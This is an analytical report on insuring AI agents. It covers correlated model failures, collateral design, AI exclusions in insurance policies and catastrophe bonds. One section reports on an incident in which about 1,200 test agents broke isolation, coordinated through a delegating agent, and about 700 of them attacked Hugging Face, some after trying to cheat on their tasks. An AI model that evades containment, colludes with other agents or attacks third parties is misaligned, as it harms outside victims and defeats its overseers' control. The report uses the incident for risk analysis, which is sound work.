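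Data on how often pairs of models fail together can also understate how often all models fail on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the pairwise failures predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. The excess depends on a small number of problems and did not carry over from open-ended mathematics to other subjects. But it resembles the shared-defect example, in which a risk that affects everyone at once is hard to detect from data on pairs.

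These overlaps make it less useful to have several models check each other's work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar result for programs that 12 models wrote to solve 224 problems. Voting achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and no combination beat the best model.

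Voting can still be more reliable than an average single model. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) used coding agents instead of human programmers to repeat a classic experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. The programs' failures overlapped, but groups of three were more reliable on average than single programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a drop in average failures from about 387 to 131 when three agent-written versions voted.

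The correlation between forecasters' errors can overstate how similar their forecasts are if the error is defined as the forecast minus the outcome, because the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, uses this definition. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events, found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, and concluded that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise. But two forecasters who guessed independently and at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, would have errors with a correlation of 0.8 on questions where half the answers are yes.

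*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the related objection that the amount of excess agreement between models depends on how the researcher allows for question difficulty. Two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will seem to depend on each other even if nothing connects them. This matters more for deciding whether a change of provider would help than for sizing the fund, which has to pay whether the agents failed because of a common flaw or because they all met the same hard case.

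The experiments also gave every model the same questions, whereas agents at different firms usually face different situations. Similar weaknesses cause simultaneous losses only if many agents face the same problem, such as when a fraudster sends one fake invoice to a thousand companies.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities by launching tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research.

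If agents fail independently with a 1% chance each year, more than 21 failures among 1,000 agents should happen less than once in a thousand years. Independent failures cannot explain 700 agents attacking the same company in the same few days, and the two investigations identify several causes. OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to agents running on two models, mainly one that OpenAI used only for internal research. Agents in separate test runs communicated through an internal service that all the runs could access. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks because of an unintended fault in the test.

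One agent also assigned work to hundreds of others, which often passed it on. When METR examined 30 agents at random, nine had received tasks that originated with this coordinator. An underwriter who had counted separate test environments would have missed the model, the service and the faulty tasks that the agents shared, and could not have foreseen the coordinator.

The incident is weaker evidence about agents in commercial use. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and it says its production safeguards would have classified the activity as unsafe. The 700 agents were also a small minority of those launched. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools to read the records and did not have all of the agents' communications.

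The collateral forfeited in the incident would depend on how the breaches were counted. If every agent's operator had posted $1 million against a breach, the operators would have forfeited $700 million for 700 separate breaches, but only $1 million for one breach by a coordinated group. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers specify in advance when several losses count as a single event.

### The CrowdStrike outage

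Cyber insurers have already dealt with a large accumulation event. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. The outage grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. Parametrix, which models cloud outages, estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube, another risk modeller, put insured losses worldwide between $400 million and $1.5 billion.

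Insurers coped well partly because their customers bore most of the cost. Many policies paid for lost business only after a waiting period of several hours, and their limits were low compared with what a large company could lose.

CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed computers, so their owners noticed immediately. A flawed update to a purchasing agent might leave it running and approving bad payments for days. But spending limits can restrict an agent's losses, while a crashed computer can halt an entire business.

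### Collateral that loses value in the same event

A stake is worth only what it can be sold for after the accident. Suppose an operator posts $1 million of shares in an AI company. If a serious failure of the company's model cuts the share price by 60%, the victims can collect only $400,000. If all 1,000 operators in the earlier example had posted the same shares, the $1 billion fund would be worth only $400 million when it owed $1 billion.

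The holder can demand more shares to allow for the fall. If the asset might lose a fraction d of its value, a stake that must still be worth B afterwards has to start at

B / (1 − d).

A stake that must still be worth $1 million after a 60% fall requires $2.5 million of shares. The relevant d is the fall in years when the holder has to pay, which can be hard to see in ordinary price movements. If the shares fell 60% only when the shared defect struck, and the defect had a 0.5% chance of striking each year, the average yearly fall would be 0.3%.

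Prices can also fall further than the original failure would justify. Trout and colleagues warn that investors might suddenly abandon the whole industry after an AI disaster. Holders of collateral would then be trying to sell at the same time. In 2008, forced sales by banks pushed prices down and led to more forced sales.

Crypto tokens issued by an agent marketplace have the same weakness. So do deposits of computing time, which may be worthless if the provider has to shut down its model. Ether, which backed the Carnegie Mellon prototype, depends less on any single AI company, but its price can fall sharply for other reasons.

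Collateral of this kind may still deter the operator that causes the crash, because that operator has the full $1 million at risk. It loses $600,000 through the fall in price and the remaining $400,000 through forfeiture. But after the price has fallen, each of its competitors has only $400,000 left at stake, and so has less reason to be careful.

Cash and short-term government bonds avoid most of this problem. An insurer's guarantee avoids it only if the insurer has not guaranteed too many similar stakes. An insurer with $100 million that backed all 1,000 operators could pay only 10% of what it owed after the shared defect caused them all to fail.

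### Spreading agents across providers

Spreading agents across providers reduces the fund required if each provider's defects occur independently. The table keeps each model's yearly chance of a defect at 0.5% and keeps the same individual risk for each agent.

| How the 1,000 agents are divided | Fund needed for 99.9% of years |
|---|---|
| All on one model | $1 billion |
| 40%, 27% and 21% on three models, the rest on small ones | about $405 million |
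| Equally among three models | about $340 million |
| Equally among ten models | about $200 million |
| No shared defects | $21 million |

The second row uses Menlo's market shares, and the largest provider accounts for almost all of the sum. Using more providers replaces a rare failure of every agent with more frequent failures of some of them, without reducing the expected loss. With three providers, a defect occurs in about 1.5% of years instead of 0.5%.

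The savings disappear if the providers' defects are related. If half of the defect risk came from a flaw shared by every model, that flaw would occur once in 400 years, and the fund would have to hold $1 billion however the operators divided their agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists reasons to expect shared flaws: companies train their models on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same earlier models, and test them in the same ways. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave, because the number of providers may overstate how diverse the models are.

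### Concentration charges

Operators have little reason to diversify on their own. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the problem to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring method can look best to each decision-maker and still make society worse off through correlated failures. Similarly, each firm that picks the best model for its agent adds to a risk that falls mostly on others.

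A concentration charge makes the firm pay for this. With Menlo's market shares, one more agent on the largest provider's model raises the required fund by about $1 million, while one more on a small provider's model raises it very little. If idle money costs 5% a year, the operator who adds an agent to the largest provider's model should pay about $50,000 a year for the extra capital, five times the agent's expected loss of $10,000.

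But such a large charge could push operators towards worse models. An operator would save money by moving to an obscure model that failed four times as often, because its expected loss would rise by only $30,000. The fund would be safer, but the clients would suffer more losses. The charge also depends on estimates of how likely each defect is and which models share it, and nobody has good data on either.

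### Limits on accumulation

A fund or insurer can instead refuse to cover more than a fixed number of agents on one model. With a limit of 100 agents per model and Menlo's market shares, the fund would accept 300 agents from the three main providers and 120 from smaller ones. The other 580 agents would have to find cover elsewhere or run without it. A limit protects the fund, but it protects the public only if agents without cover are barred from operating.

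Insurers currently manage accumulation by excluding some AI losses and keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. To set finer limits, they would need to know which model, cloud service and tools each customer's agents use. Trout and colleagues note that nobody systematically tracks these dependencies. Customers can change models during the year, so insurers would need regular reports.

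Reducing the number of agents that can fail together may be cheaper than holding collateral to cover the losses. If a provider sent each update to 5% of agents first and waited for problems to appear, a faulty update would hit 50 of the 1,000 agents and cost $50 million instead of $1 billion. Staged updates would not stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw that had been in every copy for months. For such attacks, Trout and colleagues propose circuit breakers that slow or isolate groups of agents when they behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges suspend trading. A circuit breaker works only if someone notices the abnormal behavior in time. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended.

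Operators also can't repair a defect in a model they rent. If 1,000 operators each forfeit $1 million because of the provider's mistake, the provider may owe no more than a year's fees under its contracts. Requiring a stake from the provider would give the incentive to the party that can prevent the defect. If spending $1 million a year on a precaution would halve the 0.5% chance of the defect, the rule from the $10 billion example gives a deterrence stake of $400 million. That is 40% of the $1 billion loss, whether the provider serves one large customer or a thousand small ones.

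## What makes a risk uninsurable

An operator that must post $1 million, or a model provider that must post $400 million, will often prefer to pay an insurer to guarantee the sum. But insurers turn down risks they consider uninsurable, meaning those they can't expect to cover profitably at a price customers would pay.

### Berliner's criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists them. Five concern the losses. Losses should occur at random, which in practice also means largely independently of one another. The insurer should be able to estimate how often they occur and their average size, and to survive the largest one. The customer should not know much more about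 the risk than the insurer does. The other four criteria require an adequate premium that customers can afford, policy limits acceptable to both sides, and a contract that public policy and the law allow.

If the customer knows much more than the insurer, the result can be moral hazard, described earlier, or adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose half of all firms with purchasing agents are careful and have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, while the careless half have a 5% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge $30,000 plus costs. A careful firm expects to lose only $10,000, so it may go without cover, and once the careful firms leave, the price rises to $50,000. Collateral helps a little. If every firm posts a stake that pays the first $200,000 of any loss, the premium falls to $24,000 and the overcharge to a careful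 firm falls from $20,000 to $16,000.

### Uninsurable at what price, and above what limit?

Few risks are uninsurable at every level of coverage. Trout and colleagues describe insurability as a spectrum that depends partly on the insurer's appetite for risk. An insurer that refuses to provide $1 billion in coverage may be willing to provide $10 million, or may offer the full $1 billion at a price no buyer will accept.

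Sometimes the obstacle is a lack of data. If the chance of a full payout on a $10 million policy could be anything from 0.1% to 2% a year, the expected annual loss is between $10,000 and $200,000. A cautious insurer charges for the top of that range, and customers who think their risk is near the bottom don't buy. Claims experience and engineering knowledge can both narrow the range. Trout and colleagues note that by the 1970s nuclear insurers were pricing their risks remarkably accurately with very little data.

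A risk can also be too large for the available capital, however well insurers understand it. Suppose everyone agrees that an accident costing $50 billion has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $50 million a year. But if an insurer holds $50 billion against the accident, and its investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, it must charge about $2.55 billion a year, or 51 times the expected loss. This premium is about 5% of the coverage limit, slightly below the 6–10% that insurers quoted to Trout for covering frontier developers. An insurer that uses the same capital to back several independent risks can charge less, but better data alone would barely change the price.

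### How AI agents measure up

AI agents change faster than claims data accumulate. According to Trout and colleagues, useful claims data can take a year or more to inform an insurer's pricing, while the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so last year's claims come from agents that differ substantially from those now being insured. Trout and colleagues propose testing each agent before and during the policy, much as cyber insurers use simulated attacks. Testing would help with common failures, but it is harder for the most powerful models because developers restrict access to them. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that insurers must "price uncertainty rather than risk".

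The average size of a loss is also uncertain. CSIS gives examples ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada lost after its chatbot invented a refund policy to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and attributes them all to AI systems confidently producing false content. This range overstates the uncertainty because it combines risks that an insurer could price separately. The settlement was about copyright, and another example, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a deepfake fraud.

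The largest losses appear to be growing. Trout and colleagues cite research in which agents' capabilities improve faster than their reliability (how consistently and predictably they perform). Firms then trust agents with more consequential work before the agents are reliable enough to do it. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, claiming it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements in Google's AI search results. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies.

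Agents that share a model are unlikely to fail independently, and insurers know little about how their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market and found that most answers rested on opinion instead of data. Nearly half of the underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is suggestive at best.

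In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged that generative AI violates three of Berliner's criteria and strains five more. CSIS's report gives two of the three as the maximum loss and the customer knowing more about the risk than the insurer, but it gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another. The judgment covers generative AI as a whole, and individual uses can differ. For example, a purchasing agent with a cap on its total spending has a known maximum loss from bad payments, and an insurer that receives the agent's logs can see much of what it does.

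### The incident-to-usage index

Trout and colleagues also report an encouraging result from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance and employs several of them. AIUC compared the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use.

Its incident index averages four series: reports in a public incident database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic each publish on matters such as banned accounts and harmful content. Its usage index averages five series, including the number of users, the number of messages, and business spending, which it counts twice. Each series starts at 1 in its first year, usually 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

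The ratio still fell in 44 of 45 combinations when AIUC dropped one or two series at a time. But this test can't detect a bias that affects most of the series, such as companies keeping their failures private. The incident index also mixes harms that happened with harms that the companies prevented, and several series have no figures for 2023. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. Better detection may explain part of the difference, because it increases the number of violations found.

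Even an accurate index would omit the cost of each incident, which is what an insurer most needs to know. If the average cost rose fivefold while incidents per use fell by 80%, the expected loss per use would stay the same. An insurer also pays for all the incidents a customer causes, and a customer that uses its agents 19 times as much may cause more of them even if each use is safer. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest tying premiums to usage, which would address this second problem.

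### Silent cover

Many AI losses fall under policies that insurers wrote without AI in mind. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) uses the term "silent AI" for risks that a policy neither expressly covers nor excludes. If an AI purchasing agent orders the wrong chemical, which then damages a client's warehouse, the firm's general liability policy might pay just as it would for an employee's mistake, although the insurer charged nothing extra for the agent. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks, and courts spent years deciding which older policies covered them.

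Trout and colleagues state that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. The evidence for this number is weak. Their only source is a fact sheet from the insurance broker Aon, which employs three of them, and their bibliography says they consulted it on 31 December 2025, before the March date they give. CSIS repeats the number but takes it from them. It is also hard to see how anyone could have measured it, since the same passage quotes a remark that insurers don't know their exposure and have no data.

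The broader claim that most exposure is silent is more plausible. In February 2026 the reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. But the silent share should shrink as insurers add wording about AI, because exposure stops being silent once a policy explicitly includes or excludes it.

### Exclusions

In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, a Verisk subsidiary that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which took effect for general liability policies in January 2026. Form CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Form CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The forms define generative AI as any trained system that can create content or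 responses, so the definition covers both a chatbot that drafts letters and an agent that moves money. In July 2026 the office confirmed that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

Other insurers wrote their own forms. CSIS lists AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American among the companies that asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, and cites a news report from April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. Berkley's wording applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An insurer could therefore refuse a claim because the plaintiff blamed an AI agent, even if an employee had made the mistake.

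An insurer that has permission to exclude a risk does not necessarily exclude it. AIG has said it has no current plans to use the wording it filed. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. Far fewer companies than that are involved, because insurers file separately in each state. The headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, is more direct evidence that some businesses have already lost cover.

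A business needs only one policy to cover each loss, so counting exclusions can overstate the insurers' retreat. A table that CSIS reproduces from the Geneva Association compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, but most policies were never meant to cover most losses. A general liability policy, for instance, usually wouldn't repay a client's $300,000 that a purchasing agent had sent to the wrong merchants, even without an AI exclusion. The greater danger is that each insurer assumes another policy will pay. Chubb is among the companies that filed exclusions. Its *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* tells risk managers that many AI incidents will appear as familiar claims, such as fraud or negligent advice, and advises them to rehearse how a claim would pass through all their policies.

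### Policies that cover AI expressly

There is a small market for express, or affirmative, AI cover. Munich Re's aiSure policy pays when a model performs below an agreed standard, and Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* puts the policy's limit at up to $50 million. Armilla offers up to $25 million for failures such as false outputs, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized American businesses, due on 1 January 2027, is the closest to the purchasing case. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy covers agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, and can pay for misdirected transactions.

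Policy terms can remove much of this protection. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer can't explain. If a policy names the model, a firm could lose its cover by accepting an update.

AIUC now offers limits of up to $50 million, far less than the largest AI companies need. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. Trout and colleagues think limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and standards. A $2 billion limit would be 40 times AIUC's current maximum. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to become a standard product, so the 2030 target is ambitious.

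Cyber insurers have mostly stayed in the market since the summer of 2026, when several developers disclosed that their agents had attacked other companies during tests. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording, and that insurers were generally clarifying cover instead of excluding AI. Many cyber policies require a security event such as unauthorized access, but an agent can do damage with access its owner gave it. Some insurers were discussing exclusions for losses caused by a single model failing across many customers, the kind of loss a pool handles worst. Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026) reports that the chief executive of the broker Marsh warned in October that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion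 and uncertainty".

### Do the warnings serve the sellers?

Many of the people who warn about missing cover would profit from selling it. Marsh makes its money by arranging insurance. The head of Testudo, which sells AI policies, told reporters that cover on the scale the largest developers want doesn't exist anywhere. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects the exclusions to create demand from companies that want to buy their cover back. AIUC estimates that poor insurance could cost the American economy about $200 billion in annual output within ten years. It reached that figure by adjusting a country-readiness score in an International Monetary Fund forecast by an amount it chose itself.

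Companies that sell AI insurance have an interest in exaggerating the danger, which is a good reason to distrust estimates such as the $200 billion or the 90%. But that interest doesn't explain why large insurers are giving up premiums to avoid AI risks, and much of the evidence comes from other sources. Regulators hold the exclusion filings, plaintiffs bring the lawsuits, and the developers themselves disclosed the summer's attacks. The usual defense of the sellers is that insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, because one that exaggerates the danger loses customers to cheaper rivals and one that understates it has to pay the claims. This defense is weaker for a managing general agent like Armilla, which writes policies on behalf of other insurers that bear most or all of the losses.

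### Terrorism insurance after September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American property insurers generally covered terrorism without charging separately for it. Afterwards they added exclusions for it. According to Trout and colleagues, borrowers could then no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans, which halted major construction projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in. Deaths and property damage account for about $56 billion of the roughly $150 billion in American losses. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the total to public fear, and don't estimate how much the loss of insurance added. The amount insurers owed was also disputed, because billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

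Britain had already faced a similar withdrawal. After IRA bombings in the City of London in 1992 and 1993, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and the government helped set up a mutual reinsurer, Pool Re, to keep commercial property insurable.

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. It required insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, and in return the government promised to pay most of each insurer's losses from a major attack above a deductible. Insurers came back to the market. They were not much better at predicting attacks, but they could now limit what a single attack would cost them. The government charged them nothing in advance. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

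## Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond covers part of an insurer's largest losses, as the American terrorism programme does, but with investors' money instead of the state's. If a defined disaster occurs, the investors lose some or all of their principal to the bond's sponsor, and the principal is the most they can lose. Insurers have sponsored such bonds since the 1990s, mainly against hurricanes and earthquakes, and two recent proposals would extend them to AI.

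### From principal to payout

Beazley, a London insurer, sells cyber policies that could all produce claims after one large attack. In December 2025 it sponsored a $300 million bond to cover part of that risk, and Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025) gives the terms.

The bond's issuer is PoleStar Re, a special purpose vehicle in Bermuda (a company that exists only for deals of this kind). It sold notes to investors for $300 million and signed a contract to reinsure Beazley for the same amount. The investors' principal serves as collateral for that contract, and such vehicles typically hold it in safe assets that are easy to sell. Beazley pays PoleStar Re a yearly premium, which goes to the investors as a spread on top of the interest the collateral earns. The spread and the interest together make up the coupon.

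The cover lasts until the end of 2028. If no cyber event costs Beazley more than $500 million before then, the investors get all their principal back. If one does, PoleStar Re pays Beazley from the collateral and the investors get back what is left. The notes come in three classes, each covering part of a different layer of Beazley's loss from a single event:

| Class | Layer of loss | Principal | Yearly chance of reaching the layer | Expected loss per year | Spread | Multiple |
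|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | $500–600 million | $60 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| B | $600 million–$1 billion | $100 million | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| A | $1–1.4 billion | $140 million | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |

The expected loss is a share of principal, and the multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss. If an attack cost Beazley $1.2 billion, Class C and Class B investors would lose everything and Class A investors would lose half. Beazley would receive $230 million and would have to cover the other $970 million from its own funds and other reinsurance. It pays about $25 million a year for this protection.

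Beazley does not have to worry that its reinsurer will be bankrupt when the claim arrives, because the money is already in the account. But every dollar of cover requires a dollar of principal, whereas an ordinary reinsurer can use the same capital to support several policies that are unlikely to pay out together. Brad Adderley, a lawyer who works on these deals, makes this point about data centres in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026). He expects catastrophe bonds and similar investments to cover only part of the centres' risk.

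Investors can still diversify by holding small amounts of many bonds, since each bond caps the loss before they divide it.

### Indemnity, industry-index and parametric triggers

Beazley's bond has an indemnity trigger, which depends on the sponsor's own losses. The payment therefore follows the loss closely, but investors must wait while the sponsor settles its claims, and they rely on it to settle them carefully. Indemnity triggers accounted for 81% of the $11.3 billion of bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). (ILS stands for insurance-linked securities, the wider group to which catastrophe bonds belong.)

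With an industry-index trigger, the payment depends on the insurance industry's total losses, as estimated by an outside firm such as PERILS or Verisk's PCS. A single sponsor has little influence over that estimate. Bonds with this trigger made up 15% of the quarter's issuance.

Parametric triggers, at just over 3%, depend on a physical measurement such as a storm's wind speed. They allow quick payment because nobody has to add up claims. The Geneva Association's (2026) table of cyber bonds includes Cumulus Re, a $13.75 million bond sponsored by the reinsurer Hannover Re. Its trigger is the length of an outage at the regional data centres of a major American cloud provider.

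The difference between what a bond pays and what the sponsor loses is called basis risk. In July 2024 Hurricane Beryl damaged homes, farms and power lines in Jamaica, but the government's $150 million parametric bond paid nothing because the air pressure at the storm's centre had not fallen far enough inside the areas named in the contract. The bond worked as intended, since the government had bought it for the worst storms and had other funds for lesser ones. In October 2025 the much stronger Hurricane Melissa met the conditions, and Jamaica received the full $150 million. Jamaica sponsored a new storm bond for $200 million in May 2026.

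Basis risk could be worse for AI agents, because their failures leave no obvious physical trace. If a purchasing agent approved fraudulent payments for three days, a cloud-outage bond would pay nothing, since the cloud would have been working normally.

### Pricing a layer when the whole loss has no price

Take an operator whose agents cause exactly one accident a year, with a smallest loss θ of $10 million and a tail index of 1. The expected loss is infinite, so any premium principle based on it fails. But a bond that covers only the $500 million above the first $1 billion has a finite expected loss. The chance that an accident reaches the layer is $10 million divided by $1 billion, or 1%. The expected payment is

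∫ (θ/x) dx = θ × log(1.5) ≈ $4.05 million a year, with x running from $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

That is about 0.8% of the principal. At five times the expected loss, the spread is about 4%, or $20 million a year. Beazley's Class A notes are similar, with almost the same expected loss but a higher spread.

The tail index still matters, but its effect is now limited:

| Tail index α | Chance of reaching the layer | Expected loss per year | Spread at five times expected loss |
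|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 4% | 3.4% | 17% |

Investors who assumed an index of 1 and charged 4% would still receive slightly more than the expected loss if the true index were 0.7. A high multiple therefore gives them some protection against a mistaken model.

By the same check, the modelled probabilities for Beazley's bond fall about as fast between $500 million and $1 billion as those of a Pareto loss with an index of 1.25. Chen and Wang quote an index of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses in general, which means a much heavier tail. The model could still be right, because Beazley's policies have limits that reduce its largest losses. If the index above $500 million were 0.7, the expected loss on the Class A notes would rise from 0.82% to about 1.3%, still far below the 7% that investors receive.

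An operator could not cover the whole loss by adding one layer on top of another. In the example with an index of 1, a layer covering the $100 billion above the first $1 billion has an expected loss of $46 million a year. But investors want a minimum return however unlikely the loss is, and the lowest spread on any bond issued in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.95%. At 2%, the operator would pay $2 billion a year, or 43 times the expected loss. The layer would also need more principal than the catastrophe bond market holds, and losses above $101 billion would remain uncovered.

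### The market in 2026

Outstanding catastrophe bonds totaled $65.6 billion at the end of June 2026, a record for the end of a quarter. By late November the total was $67.6 billion, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*, and sponsors had issued $22 billion of bonds since January. The November total is about 40% of the cost of the Fukushima disaster, and that money already backs other risks, mostly American storms.

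Bonds issued in the second quarter paid an average spread of 6.63%. Their average multiple, which is the spread divided by the expected loss, was 2.29, implying an expected loss of about 2.9% a year. The multiple was 3.14 a year earlier and 4.82 in the second quarter of 2023. Modelled risk does not explain this fall, because the multiple already adjusts for it. Investors had more money to put into these bonds and accepted lower spreads for the same risk. A regulator that used bond prices to measure danger would have to allow for such changes in investor demand.

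Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes don't depend on the stock market. Moneycab's *Markt für Katastrophenanleihen steuert laut Studie auf erneutes Rekordjahr zu* (2026) reports that a Swiss Re index of these bonds returned 7.7% a year from February 2002 to March 2026. That average includes years with large payouts, but most of the bonds during that period covered natural disasters that modellers had studied for decades.

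### Cyber bonds

Cyber bonds are the closest this market has come to covering AI agents. The first ones were expensive for their sponsors, with an average multiple of 7.25 in the last quarter of 2023, compared with 3.4 for natural disaster bonds, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best, reported by Artemis. Investors were unsure how to model the risk, and the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024 did not reassure them.

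The extra cost has since fallen. In Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*, AM Best says some of it remains. Beazley's 2025 bond supports this, with an average multiple of about 6.8, weighted by principal. Bonds with a low expected loss tend to have high multiples whatever they cover, so the bond's Class C is a fairer comparison. Its expected loss was a little below the market average for the second quarter of 2026, but its multiple was more than twice the market's.

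The market for cyber bonds is also small. Beazley, which describes its programme as the largest, had $670 million of cyber bonds in December 2025 (Gallin, 2025, *Beazley closes $300m cyber catastrophe bond*). For much of 2026, the only new cyber bond Artemis (2026) could find was a renewal of Cumulus Re. In November, Beazley sought at least another $200 million (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). AM Best expects few cyber bonds until the underlying insurance market grows.

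The Geneva Association (2024) found that investors generally want to cover rare, extreme cyber events and leave smaller losses to insurers. An AI catastrophe bond would probably also have to pay out only above a high loss threshold, leaving ordinary agent mistakes to stakes and insurance.

### A bond for five AI developers

The AI Frontiers commentary *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (January 2026) proposes that the companies building the most advanced models sponsor catastrophe bonds themselves. Regulators could also require a minimum amount of cover for a licence. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices. The index would draw on the work of evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute.

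The commentary assumes that a bond would lose 2% of its principal a year on average and that investors would want a risk multiple of 4 to 6. It calculates the coupon as

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to the commentary, this is a floor, and the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

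Investors usually define the multiple as the whole spread divided by the expected loss, so multiples of 4 to 6 would give a spread of 8% to 12%. The commentary's formula adds the expected loss again, which makes its multiples equivalent to 5 to 7 under the usual definition. With that definition, the same $50 million would support about $420 million to $625 million.

This matters less than the 2% expected loss, which is a guess. If investors thought the expected loss was 5% and still wanted 5 to 7 times that, the coupon would be 25% to 35%, and $50 million would support a bond of only $140 million to $200 million. Even a $500 million bond would cover only 5% of the $10 billion accident in the earlier example.

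The commentary suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume. It might be, but investors could also refuse because the contract was unclear, because they already owned too many AI shares, or because no one had sold such a bond before.

### AI risk bonds

A second design, the AI risk bond, is meant for the unpredictable behaviour of current systems, not for extreme catastrophes. Such behaviour includes exploiting a loophole in instructions or repeatedly giving false answers where accuracy matters. Each developer would define the trigger for a payout before selling the bond. Independent auditors would rate the trigger and the developer's safety practices, and investors would demand a higher yield if either was poor. If the trigger was met, the principal would go directly to the victims.

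The case for this design rests on a model of an investor who puts one unit of money either into a safe asset, which returns r, or into the bond, which returns R unless the trigger occurs and nothing if it does. If p is the chance of the trigger and a measures the investor's dislike of risk, the two choices are equally attractive when

(1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar).

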